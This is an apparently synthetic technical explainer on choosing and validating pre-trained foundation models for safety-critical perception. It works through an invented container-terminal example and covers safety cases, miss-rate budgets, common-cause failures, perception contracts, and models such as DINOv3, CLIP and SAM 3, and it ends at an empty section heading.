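# Pre-trained foundation models in safety-critical perception: when to use them and how to validate them

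## The decision and the terms it needs

A perception model is software that turns raw sensor data, like camera images, into a description of the surroundings, such as where the lane runs, which objects are vehicles and whether someone is standing ahead. Driverless vehicles, aircraft, medical scanners and industrial machines use such models, and a wrong description in any of these uses can injure someone.

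Engineers who need a perception model can train a purpose-built one for a single task, on data they control. They can also start from a foundation model, a large model that another organisation trained on broad data for use in many tasks. Starting from a foundation model can save a great deal of data collection and labelling, but the engineers then rely on training that they did not run and often cannot inspect. A regulator or customer will eventually ask them to justify that reliance.

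### Between the sensor and the action

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the world as data. Perception components turn that data into concepts the system can reason over, such as a pedestrian twelve metres ahead walking left. Planning components predict how the scene could develop and choose an action, and low-level controllers carry it out through the brakes and steering.

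The planner gets its information about the scene only from perception. If the camera records a person but the perception model reports an empty lane, the planner will compute a path through that person without making any error in its own calculations. Only a second source of information can prevent the collision.

Perception consists of several tasks. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey by two authors at the robotaxi company Zoox, lists object detection (finding and naming objects), semantic segmentation (assigning each part of an image to a category such as road or pavement) and tracking (following an object from one frame to the next).

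Whether a component is safety-critical depends on the system that uses it. Hodge and colleagues apply the term to systems in which machine-learning models for perception or decision-making can influence hazards and therefore cause harm. A person detector is safety-critical in a truck that brakes based on its output, but not in a program that sorts holiday photographs.

### An invented example: the container terminal

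To illustrate these terms, suppose an operator runs ten driverless yard trucks at a container terminal. People work in the same yard, and across the fleet a person enters a truck's path 400 times a day. Each of these is an encounter, meaning a single event in which the system must perceive something correctly, even if it spans many camera frames. A camera model must detect the person. A separate laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of the truck and can also stop the truck.

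The operator now wants to open a second terminal. Its engineers have to choose where the camera model comes from and work out how much of what they learned about it at the first terminal still holds at the second.

### Three routes to a model

The operator can get a perception model by one of three routes. On the build route, its engineers would collect and label footage of the yard and train a detector on it. On the adapt route, they would take a model that someone else had trained and use less yard footage to train it further or to train a new part on top of it. On the use-as-is route, they would install the pre-trained model without further training. This would be zero-shot use if the model had never trained on examples of the task.

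If the system's developer adapts a pre-trained model or uses one unchanged, the truck will have an inherited component. This is a model, or part of one, whose training the developer did not run and cannot fully inspect.

Software teams commonly reused pre-trained models before the practice reached vehicles. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,928 open-source GitHub projects, all written mainly in Python, with at least 100 stars and 5,000 lines of code. It found commands that load pre-trained models from public libraries in 1,209 projects, or 41 percent. In 809 of these, the commands appeared outside test and demonstration folders, which is the better measure of real use.

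The same researchers read 26 end-user applications by hand. Eleven used pre-trained models unchanged, seven used pre-trained models with further training, and eleven used models built for the application, with some applications counted more than once. The last group includes simple statistical methods that need little training. Only six applications used their own deep neural networks (the type of model that modern perception relies on), and three of those used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), for which few pre-trained models exist.

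These were general software projects, and only a third had any unit tests, so they are a poor guide to building perception for a truck. They do show that reuse had become common by 2024. Sens and colleagues also point to driving systems whose perception contains up to 28 interacting models. An engineer can choose a different route for each model in such a system.

Since then, developers have released open models made for driving. NVIDIA (2026) announced its Alpamayo family on 5 January 2026, and NVIDIA's 34-billion-parameter *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) followed on 4 August. In September, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba's Qwen releases open-source model for autonomous driving* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B, which both interprets the driving scene and plans the vehicle's movements. According to Goodtech's *Conduite autonome* (2026), it has 4 billion parameters and an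 Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

Evidence of interest is easier to find than evidence of deployment. In *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA reports more than 600,000 downloads of Alpamayo models by August 2026, but cautions against treating downloads as confirmed production use. It expects the first production vehicles with models derived from Alpamayo around late 2026 or early 2027.

According to Sathyam and Li's survey, narrow models trained on carefully labelled data do well in controlled scenarios but often degrade when faced with rare events, new sensors or new conditions. A foundation model's broader training should generally help it handle unfamiliar input and reduce the number of labelled examples it needs for each new task. However, the survey also lists heavy computing demands, invented outputs and failures on unfamiliar input among the obstacles to deployment.

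### Open weights, open data, open recipes

"Open" can refer to a model's weights, inference code, training data or training recipe. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to an input. The inference code runs the model. The recipe is the code, settings and sequence of steps that produced the weights. Neither the weights nor the inference code contains the training data or the recipe. Alpamayo 1, the first model in NVIDIA's family, illustrates the difference. It takes in video from several cameras, the vehicle's recent motion and text commands, and outputs a planned path with a written explanation.

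| Part of a release | What an integrator can do with it | Alpamayo 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, measure its output, train it further | Public |
| Inference code | Run the model the way its developer does | Public |
| Training data | See which places, conditions and people the model learned from | Private |
| Training recipe | Repeat the training, or change one step and observe the effect | Private, apart from scripts for further training |

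The research group KE:SAI says in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) that NVIDIA released the weights and inference code for Alpamayo 1 but withheld the recipe and 80,000 hours of driving data, which the group thinks NVIDIA probably selected from more than a million hours. This slightly overstates how much of the recipe is missing, because the technical paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), describes the labelling process and the stages of training in prose. NVIDIA also offers scripts for training the finished model further in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026). An integrator can therefore adapt Alpamayo with official tools, but can't repeat the original training without the data.

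It is hard to establish how much of that data is public. NVIDIA describes the training collection as "held privately" and its public driving dataset of about 1,700 hours as separate. However, NVIDIA writes on its developer site that the public dataset includes a subset of the data behind Alpamayo 1.5. Even if all the public hours had been used for training, they would make up only about 2 percent of the 80,000 hours.

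NVIDIA's descriptions of the private part are also inconsistent. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the model card published with the weights, gives the number of written driving explanations in the training data as 700,000. The August 2026 page, which covers Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 together, gives 3 million. The higher figure may be for Alpamayo 1.5, but outsiders cannot check. The card describes the sensors and the form of the labels, but does not break down the training data by place, weather or type of road user. A terminal operator using Alpamayo 1 therefore cannot tell whether its training data included any workers in high-visibility vests beside container stacks.

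Permission to use a model is separate from knowledge of how it was trained. NVIDIA first released Alpamayo 1 for non-commercial use, and by August 2026 it had put the whole family under a licence that allows commercial use. The change gave integrators new rights but no new information about the training. NVIDIA called the models "open-source" in its January announcement, but its August page lists that description as a common error, partly because the training data is private.

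NVIDIA presents the published Alpamayo models as teacher models, whose outputs developers use to train smaller models for the vehicle. It does not intend the published models themselves to run in vehicles. Although the engineer runs the smaller model's training, part of what that model learns still comes from data the engineer cannot see. In its model cards, NVIDIA tells integrators to carry out "additional testing using use-case-specific data" before deployment, however they use the models.

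KE:SAI took the opposite approach with its own driving model, publishing the weights, the code, the complete recipe and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the ones that failed. The model has 68 million parameters and trained on about 1,800 hours of public data in under a day on a single eight-processor machine, so another team could realistically repeat the work. But about 1,650 of those hours come from NVIDIA's public dataset, whose licence is revocable and expires twelve months after download. An operator who wanted to re-examine the data in the third year of service would need new permission.

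### Where the system works, and how the data can change

An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (place, weather, light, traffic, equipment) in which the system is meant to work. For the yard trucks, it might cover the paved lanes inside the terminal fence, by day and under floodlights, in rain up to a stated intensity, with the cameras mounted at a stated height. Safety claims hold only within this domain, so they do not cover a truck that drives through the gate onto a public road.

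Staying inside those conditions does not guarantee that the model has learned them. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for a car intended for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that does appear in the training images because of how its developers set up the training. The operator of an inherited component can fully specify its own operational design domain but cannot search the original training images for the rare sign.

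Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The notation for its forms uses *x* for the input (here an image) and *y* for the correct answer (here "person" or "no person"). *p*(*x*) is how often each kind of image occurs, *p*(*y*) is how often each answer is correct, and a vertical bar means "given".

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while *p*(*y*|*x*), the correct answer for a given image, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A blurred camera, heavier fog than the designers expected, or driving a car built for American roads in Britain can have the same effect. If the second terminal has dimmer lamps, people in its yard will look different in the camera images, but the correct label will still be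 "person".

In a label shift, the frequency of each class, *p*(*y*), changes, while the appearance of its members, *p*(*x*|*y*), stays the same. Suppose the second terminal has far more workers on foot, dressed and lit exactly as at the first. A detector with fixed settings would miss the same share of them, so it would miss more people in total, but a smaller share of its alarms would be false. Hodge and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a class appears that was absent from the training data. A model that can only label objects as trucks, cranes or people cannot label a forklift correctly.

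In a concept shift, the correct label for a given image changes, so *p*(*y*|*x*) changes even if the distribution of images stays the same. For example, the first terminal might count a driver sitting in a parked, open-sided vehicle as part of the vehicle, while the second requires trucks to treat that driver as a person. Broad training may help a foundation model cope with dim lamps, but the model cannot learn from it which rule the second terminal has adopted.

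Real changes often combine these. In another of the review's examples, a hospital robot that has worked with staff starts working with patients in the same building, and encounters both new inputs and new meanings.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For the first terminal, the argument might begin with the claim that the trucks can share the yard with people at an acceptable level of risk. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the camera model detects a person in time and that the laser scanner can stop the truck when the camera model fails, each backed by test results or analysis. The required contents of a safety case depend on the industry and the route. A component's assurance burden is the evidence and work needed to justify relying on it. An inherited component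 requires a different mix of evidence and work because the developer has no training records of its own to offer.

Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case as a document that someone must approve before deployment and that the operator must maintain for as long as the system runs. The stated environment is part of the claim, so when the operator moves the trucks to a second terminal, each piece of evidence from the first counts only as far as the engineers can show that the difference does not matter.

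## Setting what the perception component must achieve

The safety case for the first terminal included the claim that the camera model detects a person in time. Engineers cannot test that claim until they have decided who counts as a person, how early the model must detect them and how often it may fail. They should decide this before choosing a model, or they will be tempted to write a requirement that their favourite already meets.

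### From a hazard to a measurable requirement

Engineers derive the component's requirements from the harm the system could cause. Those who follow *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) identify the system's hazards, then determine which failures in the component's output could contribute to each one. They also state how much risk is acceptable, based on standards, an existing system's performance, or the judgement of people who know the setting. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how to turn that system-level figure into component targets, mainly by using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a dangerous event back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.

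Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, carry out such a calculation for a car. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The numbers are illustrative. In their scenario, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes, the car ahead steers around it, and the automated car has to react. They calculate the risk as:

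injury rate = how often the scenario occurs × probability that the system fails to react × probability of a collision × probability of injury

The scenario occurs once in 50 operating hours. Without a reaction, a collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would therefore cause 0.002 deaths an hour. Werling and colleagues allow this scenario one death in a billion hours, which is a tenth of the human drivers' overall rate in their example. To meet that limit, the system may fail to react in at most one encounter in two million. It cannot react to a vehicle it has not detected, so perception as a whole must fail no more often than that.

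Writing a requirement is only one way to deal with a hazard. Werling and colleagues accept the risk of some very rare scenarios, such as a tree falling between two cars in a traffic jam. They also describe removing the automatic lane-changing function when the sensors seem unlikely to reach the required failure rate. Changing what the product does usually reduces risk the most.

At the invented terminal, the hazard is a truck striking a person on foot. Suppose a truck travels at 5 metres per second, the camera model has half a second to report a person, and the brakes take another half second to respond before slowing the truck by 2.5 metres per second every second. The truck travels up to 2.5 metres before the model reports the person, 2.5 metres before the brakes respond, and 5 metres while stopping. With 2 metres of clearance, the person must be visible from 12 metres away. At half the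 speed, this distance falls to 5.75 metres, so a lower speed limit at blind corners might achieve more than a better detector. Assume that the operator has set speed limits and placed fences so that everyone who enters a truck's path is visible in time.

The requirement for the camera model could then read as follows.

| Element | Requirement at the terminal (invented) |
|---|---|
| Object | Any person in the truck's path, whether standing, crouching or up to half hidden |
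| Distance | Visible from 12 metres |
| Time limit | Reported within 0.5 seconds |
| Conditions | Daylight or working floodlights, rain up to a stated intensity, clean lens |
| Permitted miss rate | 1 encounter in 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of encounters in which the component fails to report in time what it must report. The step after next, which divides the target between the camera and the scanner, explains the figure of 1 in 1,000.

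Nobody can list the correct output for every possible image, so *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) recommends writing requirements as guarantees that the component must meet whenever its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. A clean lens is one such assumption. The camera model then does not have to work through mud, but the operator needs another way to keep the lens clean or to stop the truck when the lens is dirty.

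### Why a benchmark score does not answer the requirement

Publishers of detection models usually report accuracy as mean average precision (mAP). Testers compare the boxes that a model draws around objects with reference boxes, and count a detection as correct if the two overlap enough. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a detection raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number for each class of object, and mAP is the mean across classes.

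This mean can hide poor performance on the class that matters most. A detector with an average precision of 0.95 on nine kinds of vehicle and equipment but only 0.60 on people has an mAP of 0.915. It would rank above a detector that scored 0.90 on all ten classes, although the second is far better at detecting people.

An average over frames also doesn't show how long each miss lasts. Suppose each encounter at the terminal spans 40 camera frames and the model misses the person in 5 percent of frames, or 2,000 of the 40,000 frames in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are scattered, with two in each encounter, the truck may still react in time every time. But if they come in long runs, the model could miss the person for the whole of 50 encounters, which is 50 times the permitted number. Long runs are likely because consecutive frames look alike, and whatever hides a person in one frame will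 often hide them in the next.

The score has other mismatches with the task. It combines results from many confidence settings, although the truck will run at only one, and it counts a person missed at 60 metres the same as one missed at 6 metres.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British standards body BSI, shows how to turn a safety requirement into a benchmark threshold. His example starts with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many detections its decision software needs and how far it takes to stop. They conclude that the component must detect stop signs correctly in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. After adding limits on false detections and position errors, they use a single threshold to represent all of these requirements,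 a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

Hawkins cautions that engineers must still justify this threshold against the original requirements. Looking at one class avoids the problem of averaging across classes. But unlike a miss rate per encounter, neither the mAP threshold nor the 95 percent figure limits how many consecutive frames the model can miss.

Engineers can also account for the consequences of errors during training. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), researchers penalised a model's errors according to how much they raised the risk for the whole system. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, their techniques increased safety by up to 37 percent over a baseline. The researchers warned that the techniques did not guarantee safety and that such a system would still need testing.

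### Dividing the target between the camera and the scanner

Suppose the operator decides that the camera and the laser scanner may both miss the same person in at most 1 in 10 million encounters. With 400 encounters a day, or 146,000 a year, that is about one joint failure in 68 years. A joint failure does not always injure someone, since the person may step aside. If one in ten led to a serious injury, the target would correspond to one such injury in about 685 years. A real operator would start with an acceptable injury rate and calculate the joint-failure target from it.

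The engineers allow the camera 1 miss in 1,000 encounters and the scanner 1 in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the probability that both miss the same person is the product of these rates, 1 in 10 million. In a year, the camera would miss 146 people and the scanner about 15, but they would almost never miss the same person.

Splitting the target makes each part much easier to achieve and test, as Werling and colleagues show with a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. The researchers add one to each count and two to the number of encounters so that a sensor with no observed misses does not appear perfect. This gives miss rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. Assuming that the sensors fail independently, the researchers multiply the rates for each pair, add the results and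 make a small correction for all three failing. This gives about 1.1 system failures in 100,000 encounters.

At the terminal, that assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the camera's misses occur in conditions that also blind the scanner, such as dense spray or a cloud of dust. Then about 7.3 of the 146 camera misses a year are joint failures, which is 500 times the target.

| Share of camera misses in which the scanner also fails | Joint failures per year | Average interval |
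|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent (independent failures) | 0.0146 | 68 years |
| 5 percent | 7.3 | 50 days |
| 50 percent | 73 | 5 days |

Neither device has exceeded its own allowance. The camera still misses 146 people a year, and the 7.3 joint failures fit within the scanner's allowance of about 15. Engineers who tested each device separately could conclude that both met their requirements, so they also need evidence about joint failures.

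This is a common-cause failure, in which two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. Improving one safeguard may not help much. If the camera missed a tenth as many people but 5 percent of those misses still coincided with scanner failures, the two would fail together 0.73 times a year, 50 times the target. Independent failures also used up the original budget, leaving no room for shared causes. The engineers could reserve half the target for shared causes and tighten the scanner's allowance for independent failures to 1 in 20,000. Shared causes could then account for at most 1 in 20,000 camera misses.

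Different types of sensor can fail for the same reasons. Werling and colleagues report that radar and laser scanners both sometimes have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long stopping distances.

Pre-trained models can add a common cause of failure inside the software. Many vision models consist of a backbone, which turns an image into numerical features, and a head, which turns those features into the output the task needs. Suppose the operator replaced the scanner with a second camera model that shared the first model's pre-trained backbone. If the backbone produced nearly the same features for a worker crouching beside a dark container as for the container alone, both heads would probably miss the worker. Separate cameras and separately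 trained heads would not restore the lost information. If half of the first model's misses came from weaknesses in the shared backbone, the trucks would have 73 joint failures a year.

The same problem can affect a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks during operation whether the perception model can be trusted. A monitor that reads features from the model's own backbone may detect nothing unusual in the images that the model gets wrong.

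Werling and colleagues train their camera, radar and laser channels on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. An integrator with two inherited components often cannot confirm that their training data are independent. Even backbones from different suppliers may have been trained on many of the same public images. Without evidence that the training data are independent, engineers should not multiply the two miss rates as if the failures were independent.

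### Perception contracts

A miss rate limits how often the camera model may fail to report a person, but it does not establish what the truck will do when the model reports the person at slightly the wrong distance. A perception contract covers such errors by stating a bound on perception error within which engineers have proved the controller safe.

At the terminal, a truck needs 7.5 metres to stop after a braking command, or 9.5 metres with clearance. Suppose the contract requires that the reported distance never exceed the true distance by more than 1 metre. If the controller brakes whenever the reported distance is 10.5 metres or less, it will brake by the time the person is 9.5 metres away. The engineers can prove this without knowing how the camera model works, but they need separate evidence that the model stays within the 1-metre bound. The miss rate still matters because failing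 to detect a person also violates the contract.

Formally, a contract *M* gives a set of permitted outputs, *M*(*x*), for every true state *x* of the system. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the model's actual output is in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: whichever permitted output the controller receives, its action keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states.

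*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applied the idea to vision-based aircraft landing, includes a proof that the two conditions together make the system safe. In the proof, the system starts in a safe state. Conformance means the model's output is one of those permitted, and correctness means every permitted output leads to another safe state, so the same reasoning applies at the next time step.

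Conformance is the harder condition to establish, since nobody can check a neural network on every possible image. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) treats perfect conformance as too strong a requirement and allows approximately correct contracts. It also presents the contract as an interface, so engineers can combine any perception model with any controller designed for the same contract. A terminal operator could then replace one pre-trained model with another and keep the proof about the controller, but would need new evidence that the replacement conforms.

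These contracts start from the true state, which a moving truck does not know. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) instead starts from the model's output and finds the set of true states that could have produced it, called the preimage. If the terminal's camera model reports a person at 11 metres, the true distance could be as little as 10 metres under the contract above. With this method, the controller would act as if the person were 10 metres away.

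Offline, the researchers run the perception models in simulation and record their outputs alongside the true states. They use about 5,000 of these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network to estimate the preimage. The network produces a range of possible answers instead of one, so at runtime they sample it repeatedly for each new output, select the riskiest state within the safe set, and pass the corresponding corrected observation to the controller. Because the method treats the perception model as a black box, engineers could apply it to an inherited component without access to its training data.

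The safety proof holds only if the controller is safe when perception is perfect and experts have identified the environmental conditions that matter most. An action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. Above all, the set of possible states must always contain the true one.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars that followed a lane and kept their distance from the vehicle ahead. The cars used two existing vision models, YOLOv8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lanes, both trained further on simulated images. Three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the learned models the car collided or left its lane in 45, and only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73 percent) safe and kept the other nine safe.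 Journeys in those 33 scenarios took an average of 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception, so the cars did not become safe merely by stopping.

In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state sometimes fell outside the estimated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, but the proof requires 100 percent. The researchers acknowledge that any method that learns the set from data will have this problem. The correction worked well in a difficult simulation, but it did not provide the theorem's guarantee, and the researchers did not test it on a real vehicle.

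The results also varied with the controller. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third, although the perception models, roads and weather were the same. An error bound that is adequate for one controller may be inadequate for another, so engineers cannot set a perception requirement without considering the controller.

### When nobody has derived the target

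Standards and published examples often start after the hardest part of this derivation. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues observed in *The missing link* (2021) that safety cases for automated vehicles set requirements for the whole vehicle, while proposed safety cases for perception dealt with the component's performance. They found no argument connecting the two and proposed a template for one.

In 2025, Werling and colleagues made a similar criticism of car-industry standards. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, assumes that engineers have already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into performance requirements for the AI component. It relies on two older standards for that conversion. ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of perception and decision-making, calls for the conversion but is vague about how to do it. ISO 26262, which covers hardware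 and software faults, assigns each hazard an integrity level that determines how rigorous the engineering must be. For the vehicle stopped between lanes, its tables give level B on a scale from A to D, which does not specify how often perception may fail.

Published examples support the criticism. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) set out requirements for a track detector on a driverless train but leave the performance thresholds as symbols for a team of experts to fill in. They warn that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence, because their effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear. The stop-sign example from Hawkins never gives the permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles, so readers cannot check whether 95 percent of frames is enough. Both publications aim to illustrate a method, so the missing numbers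 are not a fault. But an engineer who copied the 0.90 threshold into another project would have a target with no known connection to injuries.

As a remedy, Werling and colleagues propose modeling the whole chain from scenario to injury. For each hazardous scenario, engineers run experiments to find out which conditions affect each sensor. They draw a graph of the dependencies, including any condition that affects several sensors, and estimate the probabilities from fleet data, test-track trials and accident statistics. They then simulate the scenario many times with different combinations of conditions and errors, and check whether the resulting injury rate is within the design's risk budget.

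In the example of the vehicle stopped between lanes, 100,000 simulated cases gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million operating hours. That was more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined, even though the design had three types of sensor. The analysis showed that the car's speed contributed most to the risk and that more accurate braking control would barely help. Reacting to detections sooner would have caused more false braking, and a lower general speed limit would have made the system much less useful. The engineers instead met the budget by limiting how much faster the car could travel than traffic in the neighbouring lanes, without changing the perception models.

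The approach addresses the criticism directly, but outsiders cannot judge how well it worked at BMW because the published figures are illustrative. It also relies on data from a large customer fleet, which an operator with ten trucks does not have. For early development, Werling and colleagues recommend simpler fault trees with assumed values that engineers replace as data arrive. The terminal's engineers could begin with the budget above. They would first replace the assumed 5 percent overlap between camera and scanner failures, since the number of joint failures rises almost in direct proportion to it.

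## How pre-trained vision models work and where they can sit in a system

The terminal's camera model is allowed to miss 1 person in 1,000 encounters. Developers of general vision models don't train for that target. They choose a loss, a number that rises as the model's outputs move away from what they want, and adjust the weights to lower it. If a property barely affects the loss, only testing will show whether it turned out well.

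Four families of pre-trained vision model could be useful at the terminal.

| Family | Example | Output | What the truck would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised encoder | DINOv3 | A list of numbers for each part of the image | A head that turns the numbers into people and positions |
| Image-text model | CLIP | A score for how well an image matches a caption | The person's position and distance |
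| Promptable segmenter | SAM 3.1 | An outline of every object that matches a phrase | The person's distance |
| Open-vocabulary detector | Grounding DINO | A box and a score for every object that matches a phrase | The person's distance, and tracking between frames |

### Self-supervised encoders

A self-supervised encoder learns from images without labels. Meta released one such encoder, DINOv3, in August 2025, and *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) still describes it as the latest in its series. DINOv3 divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It calculates a list of numbers, called features, for each patch and another list for the whole image.

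Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, train two copies of the network together, a student and a teacher:

1. The software cuts two large crops and eight small ones out of each image.
2. The student learns to give one crop the same image-level output that the teacher gives a different crop of the same image.
3. The software hides some patches from the student, which learns to predict the teacher's output for them.
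4. The teacher's weights move slowly towards the student's, and the cycle repeats.

The loss for this phase is:

total loss = image-level loss + patch-level loss + 0.1 × spreading loss

The last term pushes the features of different images apart. Together, the terms reward features that stay stable when the framing changes and that reflect an object's surroundings.

Pre-trained vision models do not reliably preserve local detail. During long training runs, image classification kept improving, but segmentation began to decline after about 200,000 steps because the features of unrelated patches became too similar. This is one way a backbone could confuse a worker with a container.

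Siméoni and colleagues responded with Gram anchoring, which compares the student with an earlier copy of the teacher. Let *X* be a table with one row of features for each patch from the student, and *G* the same table from the earlier copy, with every row scaled to length 1. The product *XX*ᵀ then gives the similarity between every pair of patches, and the extra loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of similarities:

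Gram loss = ‖*XX*ᵀ − *GG*ᵀ‖²

Gram anchoring lets the features change as long as the pattern of similarities between them stays the same. Segmentation improved markedly within 10,000 steps. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that this loss covers only relations within a single view, so it does not explicitly require the same worker to have similar features from two camera angles. Researchers are still looking for better remedies. On a small model, the method in *CODI* (2026) beat Gram anchoring by 1.2 points on a standard segmentation score.

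Pre-training does not compare the features with measured distances. A head can learn to estimate distance from them, but it needs measured examples.

Small objects are a further weakness. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a yard camera that covers 90 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall and 12 metres away is about 136 pixels tall, or 8.5 patches. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels wide to save computing time reduces the person's height to fewer than three patches, or about one and a half if their lower half is hidden.

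The training images also limit what an integrator can find out. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2's features to group similar images, then drew a balanced selection of 1.689 billion from the groups. They then added images that resembled those in chosen datasets, along with public collections that include street scenes. If DINOv2 gave dock workers and pedestrians nearly the same features, the balanced selection might include few dock workers.

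The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for the largest DINOv2. *UltraBench 2* (2026) lists smaller versions with 86 million and 307 million parameters.

### Image-text models

An image-text model learns which captions belong to which pictures. OpenAI introduced the best-known example, CLIP, in 2021. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder jointly, so that their outputs can be compared directly (Gupta and Passerone, 2025, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*).

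Training uses batches of *N* images with their captions. The encoders turn image *i* into a vector *u*ᵢ and caption *j* into a vector *v*ⱼ, both scaled to length 1. The similarity of the two is *s*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ, and a learned number *τ*, the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The contrastive loss is:

loss = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) ) + log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/*τ*) ) ]

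The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image *i* among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption *i*. The loss approaches zero as both approach 1.

Training a model to match images with captions rewards any feature that helps distinguish one caption from another. If the caption of a harbour photograph is "container ship at dusk", the model can match the two perfectly without representing a dock worker in the corner. The loss also doesn't require the model to locate anything in the image.

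The resulting scores are poor measures of confidence, because each caption's score depends on which other captions the model is given. Suppose an image of the yard has a similarity of 0.22 with "a person in a yard" and 0.24 with "an empty yard", and *τ* is 0.01. The model gives the first caption a probability of 12 percent. If an engineer adds the caption "a stack of containers", with a similarity of 0.27, that probability falls to 0.6 percent, although the image hasn't changed.

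SigLIP avoids this competition between captions by treating each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both released in 2025, were each trained on more than 40 billion pairs, according to Siméoni and colleagues. SigLIP 2's image encoders range from 86 million to about 1 billion parameters. Developers can also add language to an existing encoder. For example, dino.txt keeps a DINOv3 backbone frozen and trains only a text encoder and a small vision head (*Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection*, 2026).

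### Promptable segmenters

Meta released the first Segment Anything Model (SAM) in 2023. Given a point or box on an image, it outlined the object there. SAM 2 extended this to video. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, November 2025) introduced a version that also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or an example image. This version outlines every matching object and follows each one through a video.

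SAM 3 starts from Perception Encoder's image and text encoders. Its developers train a detector on top of them, freeze the backbone, and then train a tracker. The detector learns from images paired with phrases and object outlines, so training rewards accurate outlines and correct decisions about whether each object matches the phrase.

The detector makes that decision in two parts. A presence score estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in the image. Each candidate object then has its own score, which assumes that it does:

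final score = presence score × candidate's own score

Carion and colleagues found that this separation improved recognition, but it could also make the model miss several people at once. Suppose two half-hidden workers have scores of 0.95 and 0.90, but the presence score for "person" is only 0.4. Their final scores are 0.38 and 0.36, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would report neither.

Carion and colleagues also tested the effect of training on hard negatives, which are plausible phrases for things that are not in the image. Training with 30 hard negatives per image raised the model's score for judging whether an object is present from 0.44 to 0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 is perfect. The accuracy of the outlines barely changed, so learning to outline objects evidently does not teach a model to recognise when they are absent.

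In a calibrated model, for example, 90 percent of detections with a confidence score of 0.9 are correct. Carion and colleagues note that average precision ignores calibration. They count only detections with scores above 0.5, which they say enforces good calibration. But this checks the scores at only one threshold, so more than 10 percent of detections with a score of 0.9 could still be wrong.

Meta released SAM 3.1 on 27 March 2026 to track many objects faster. The software vendor Mixpeek lists it at 848 million parameters and about 31 milliseconds per frame when tracking 16 objects on an H100, a data-centre processor. A truck's computer would probably be slower.

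### Open-vocabulary detectors

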